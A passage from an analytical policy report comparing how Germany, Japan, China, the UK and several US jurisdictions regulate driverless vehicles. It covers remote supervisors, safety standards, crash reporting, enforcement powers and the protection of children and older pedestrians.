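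There is little evidence yet of how well the supervisor rules work. The research service found in May 2026 that Level 4 vehicles had not reached German roads in significant numbers. EU-wide approval is available only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. The Bundestag passed another amendment to the Road Traffic Act in March 2026 (Bundesrat, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026), but the ordinance as amended in May keeps the technical supervisor.

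### Supervisors in Japan and China

Japan's amended Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services since April 2023. An operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor, who is not a driver and can ride in the vehicle or monitor it remotely. The supervisor's duties after a crash include calling the emergency services and sending someone to the scene, so the rule mainly limits harm after a collision.

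China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines in December 2023. They require a person in most automated taxis, but a city government can let fully automated taxis operate in a designated area with at least one remote safety worker for every three taxis. At that ratio, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026 would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70.

More remote staff would shorten a queue like the one during the San Francisco power cut, but even someone watching only three cars could rarely stop one within a second. When a car loses its connection, China's draft national standard on how cars should cope without remote help would do more than extra staff.

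### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on how well the vehicle must drive. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. According to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the government must consider these principles when assessing whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally.

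The British standard is higher than that of the average driver. Germany's test for approving an operating area is whether the vehicles would endanger people significantly more than ordinary local traffic does, which is closer to the average. The British standard is better for pedestrians but harder to measure, because the crash rate of careful drivers is unknown.

Officials will therefore have to judge how a vehicle behaves as well as count its crashes. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* groups expected behaviour under five themes: vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. Anticipation would matter most in a case like Santa Monica, where the computer reacted quickly but a careful driver might already have slowed down. Judging behaviour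 can address errors that no fault monitor would detect, if assessors test for them before the vehicle carries passengers.

The Act distinguishes a driver from a "user-in-charge", a person on board who is in a position to take control of the vehicle "but is not controlling it", as quoted in SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Trips without a user-in-charge also need a licensed operator to oversee them.

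The government published its draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June 2026. There were ten, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. How strict the standard is will depend on the final wording and the tests officials use to apply it.

### Who is in charge in the United States?

In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates vehicles, while the states regulate drivers and traffic. This division is harder to apply to an automated driving system, which is part of the vehicle but also does the driver's job. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) gives two examples from California, which now requires a voice link for emergency crews and a visible sign that the system is driving. Both requirements are arguably design rules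 that only the federal government can make.

A state or city rule requiring a monitoring driver could face a similar objection. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, so a rule that someone must be able to steer it would in effect require Zoox to redesign the vehicle.

Federal law does not require a company to prove that its automated driving system is safe before using it. NHTSA invites companies to publish voluntary safety assessments but does not approve them. Its main powers apply after a problem appears, when it can investigate a defect and seek a recall. A recall can correct the same error in thousands of cars, but it does not help anyone the error has already injured.

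NHTSA uses its Standing General Order, which it has amended three times since 2021, to help find these problems. Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, even if someone switched the system off just before impact, as the safety driver did in Tempe.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists 927 reported crashes in the previous 12 months. It also lists 218 injury crashes and two deaths since reporting began in 2021. Of the injury crashes, 183 caused minor injuries and seven caused serious ones. Without mileage figures, these totals cannot show whether the vehicles are becoming safer. They also leave out traffic violations that cause no crash.

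Members of Congress from both parties have asked for more scrutiny of remote staff. After his inquiry into the seven companies, Markey (2026), a Democrat, asked NHTSA on 31 March to open an investigation. He accepted that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and might be an important backup, but objected to the companies' secrecy about the assistants' work.

Carter, a Republican congressman from Georgia, had written to the transportation secretary in February about remote staff overseas (Carter, 2026). He argued that people unfamiliar with American signs and traffic laws create avoidable risks, particularly in places like school zones. The concern is reasonable, but the remote worker who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan. Both letters asked for investigations, which would not by themselves set a standard for training, staffing or delay.

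### California's permits and penalties

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars and other light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles at each stage, and heavy vehicles 500,000.

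For light vehicles, these distances are too short to show that pedestrians are safe. At Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate, drivers would injure about 0.03 pedestrians over 100,000 miles. Even a fleet ten times as dangerous would have a 71% chance of injuring none over that distance. The more important requirement is the safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. It must cover at least 14 areas, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) evaluates it. The DMV must refuse a permit if the vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", but Covington notes that the rules do not define the term.

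The DMV can now respond to a problem without shutting down a whole service. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it had rarely done. It can now limit a fleet's size, area, speed or hours, and require a test driver or other staff in the vehicle. After a series of school-bus violations, for example, it could keep a company's cars away from schools at drop-off time, a restriction that Austin's school district could demand but not impose.

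The DMV had already required safety drivers in one case. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the Assembly's paper, a diagnostic check had flagged a tiny rounding difference as a location error and switched off the driving system, and the vehicle crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV later restored the company's permit on condition that it used a safety driver. A safety driver with the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds would have been slightly too late to prevent this crash, although an alert one might have taken over in time.

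Remote assistants and remote drivers need training and a valid driving licence, and must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop. The DMV told the Assembly that it accepts foreign licences. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the rules set no such limit for remote drivers of cars. The DMV's summary mentions no minimum number of staff per car and no limit on delays or wrong answers.

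The rules are more specific about emergencies. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco power cut, one call to Waymo had been on hold for 53 minutes. Local officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. These measures help when a stopped car blocks an ambulance, but not when a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

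Police can now issue a "notice of noncompliance" when they see a driverless vehicle break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer thought the vehicle could have injured someone. According to the Assembly's paper, the notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the company to report its own violations.

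California has also replaced its unreliable disengagement reports. Companies must now report system failures, collisions and total mileage, including for commercial services. If the DMV publishes the figures, outsiders should be able to compare companies' crash rates. Companies must also report each "immobilization", when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it. The definition excludes cars that wait for a remote assistant and then continue. During the power cut, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, but people had to retrieve them in only 63 known cases.

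### Texas trusts the company's statement

Texas requires a company to have authorization before it carries passengers or goods in vehicles without a human driver. According to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the applicant acknowledges a six-part statement, which includes requirements that the vehicle be able to obey traffic laws and reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails. The company must also give the state a plan for emergency crews. The authorization is free and does not expire, and the department lists no minimum test mileage or standards for remote staff.

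On paper, this covers faults that the vehicle detects. Errors it misses are left mainly to enforcement afterward. The Texas DMV can suspend or restrict a company whose vehicles have caused serious bodily injury or are likely to, but it must first give the company time to correct the problem. The department's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced a public complaint process for such dangers in June.

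The injury threshold may be too high for violations like those in Austin. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous, but any one violation is unlikely to cause a serious injury. The department says it is unlikely to act on cases below the threshold, which leaves them to the police. A better rule would let the department act on repeated violations before one of them injures a child.

### Attempts to require a person on board

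A proposed Minneapolis ordinance would have required a licensed driver in every automated car and required companies to hold a city licence, starting in October 2027. Four council members, Robin Wonsley, Jamal Osman, Jason Chavez and Aurin Chowdhury, drafted it. They cited traffic safety and rideshare drivers' incomes, according to *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars* (Timar-Wilcox, 2026).

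The council approved the ordinance on 1 October 2026. The next day, Mayor Jacob Frey said it "doesn't make sense" (Longworth 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). He vetoed it, and the vote to override him failed 7–5, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. MPR News reports that supporters plan to try again.

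Minnesota has no specific rules for automated vehicles, because its legislature considered some in 2026 but passed none. The veto in Minneapolis therefore left the city without either the proposed driver requirement or the licensing system, which could have been useful on its own. Neighbouring St. Paul authorised a study instead, according to *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto* (Pofahl, 2026).

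A Texas bill introduced in 2025 would have required a human operator on board any automated vehicle that lacked a permit under a new licensing scheme, according to the text published by the Texas Legislature. The rules Texas now enforces contain no such requirement. A Massachusetts bill backed by the Teamsters would require an operator in every automated vehicle. Covington reports that the union's California branch has also promised to challenge that state's new rules in court.

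Other cities are asking for more power over the vehicles. San Diego's council called for stronger safeguards in September 2026, after months in which driverless taxis had obstructed emergency crews elsewhere (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles* (San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, 2026) describes the measure as a resolution for local control. It is a request to the state and does not require a human in the cars.

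### Rules written for children and older people

Germany's ordinary traffic regulations contain the clearest rule. They require drivers to take special care around children, older people and people who need help, particularly by slowing down and being ready to brake. An automated vehicle has to obey traffic rules by itself, so this duty should apply to its software too. The rule addresses driving too fast before a child runs into the road, which is the failure that matters most in that situation.

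When a vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, German law also forbids it from choosing between them based on personal characteristics. A designer therefore may not program it to spare a child by endangering an older person. The vehicle may still slow down early for either of them.

American states' rules for protecting children, such as school-bus laws and school-zone speed limits, also apply to driverless vehicles. California's new rules add some indirect protection by keeping heavy driverless trucks off most local streets with limits of 25 mph or less, unless the street is on a direct route to a depot or similar site. But they require reports of hard braking by test vehicles only on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, so the reports would not include a car that brakes hard for a child on a 25 mph school street.

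Texas's six-part statement, the DMV's summary of California's rules and the five British themes all omit children, older people and disabled pedestrians. The German ordinance requires a vehicle to detect other road users and predict their movements, but that clause sets no separate standard for children or for people using wheelchairs or walking frames. The DMV could fill this gap in California without creating a new kind of permit, by asking for miss rates by age and mobility aid in the safety case that companies must already submit.
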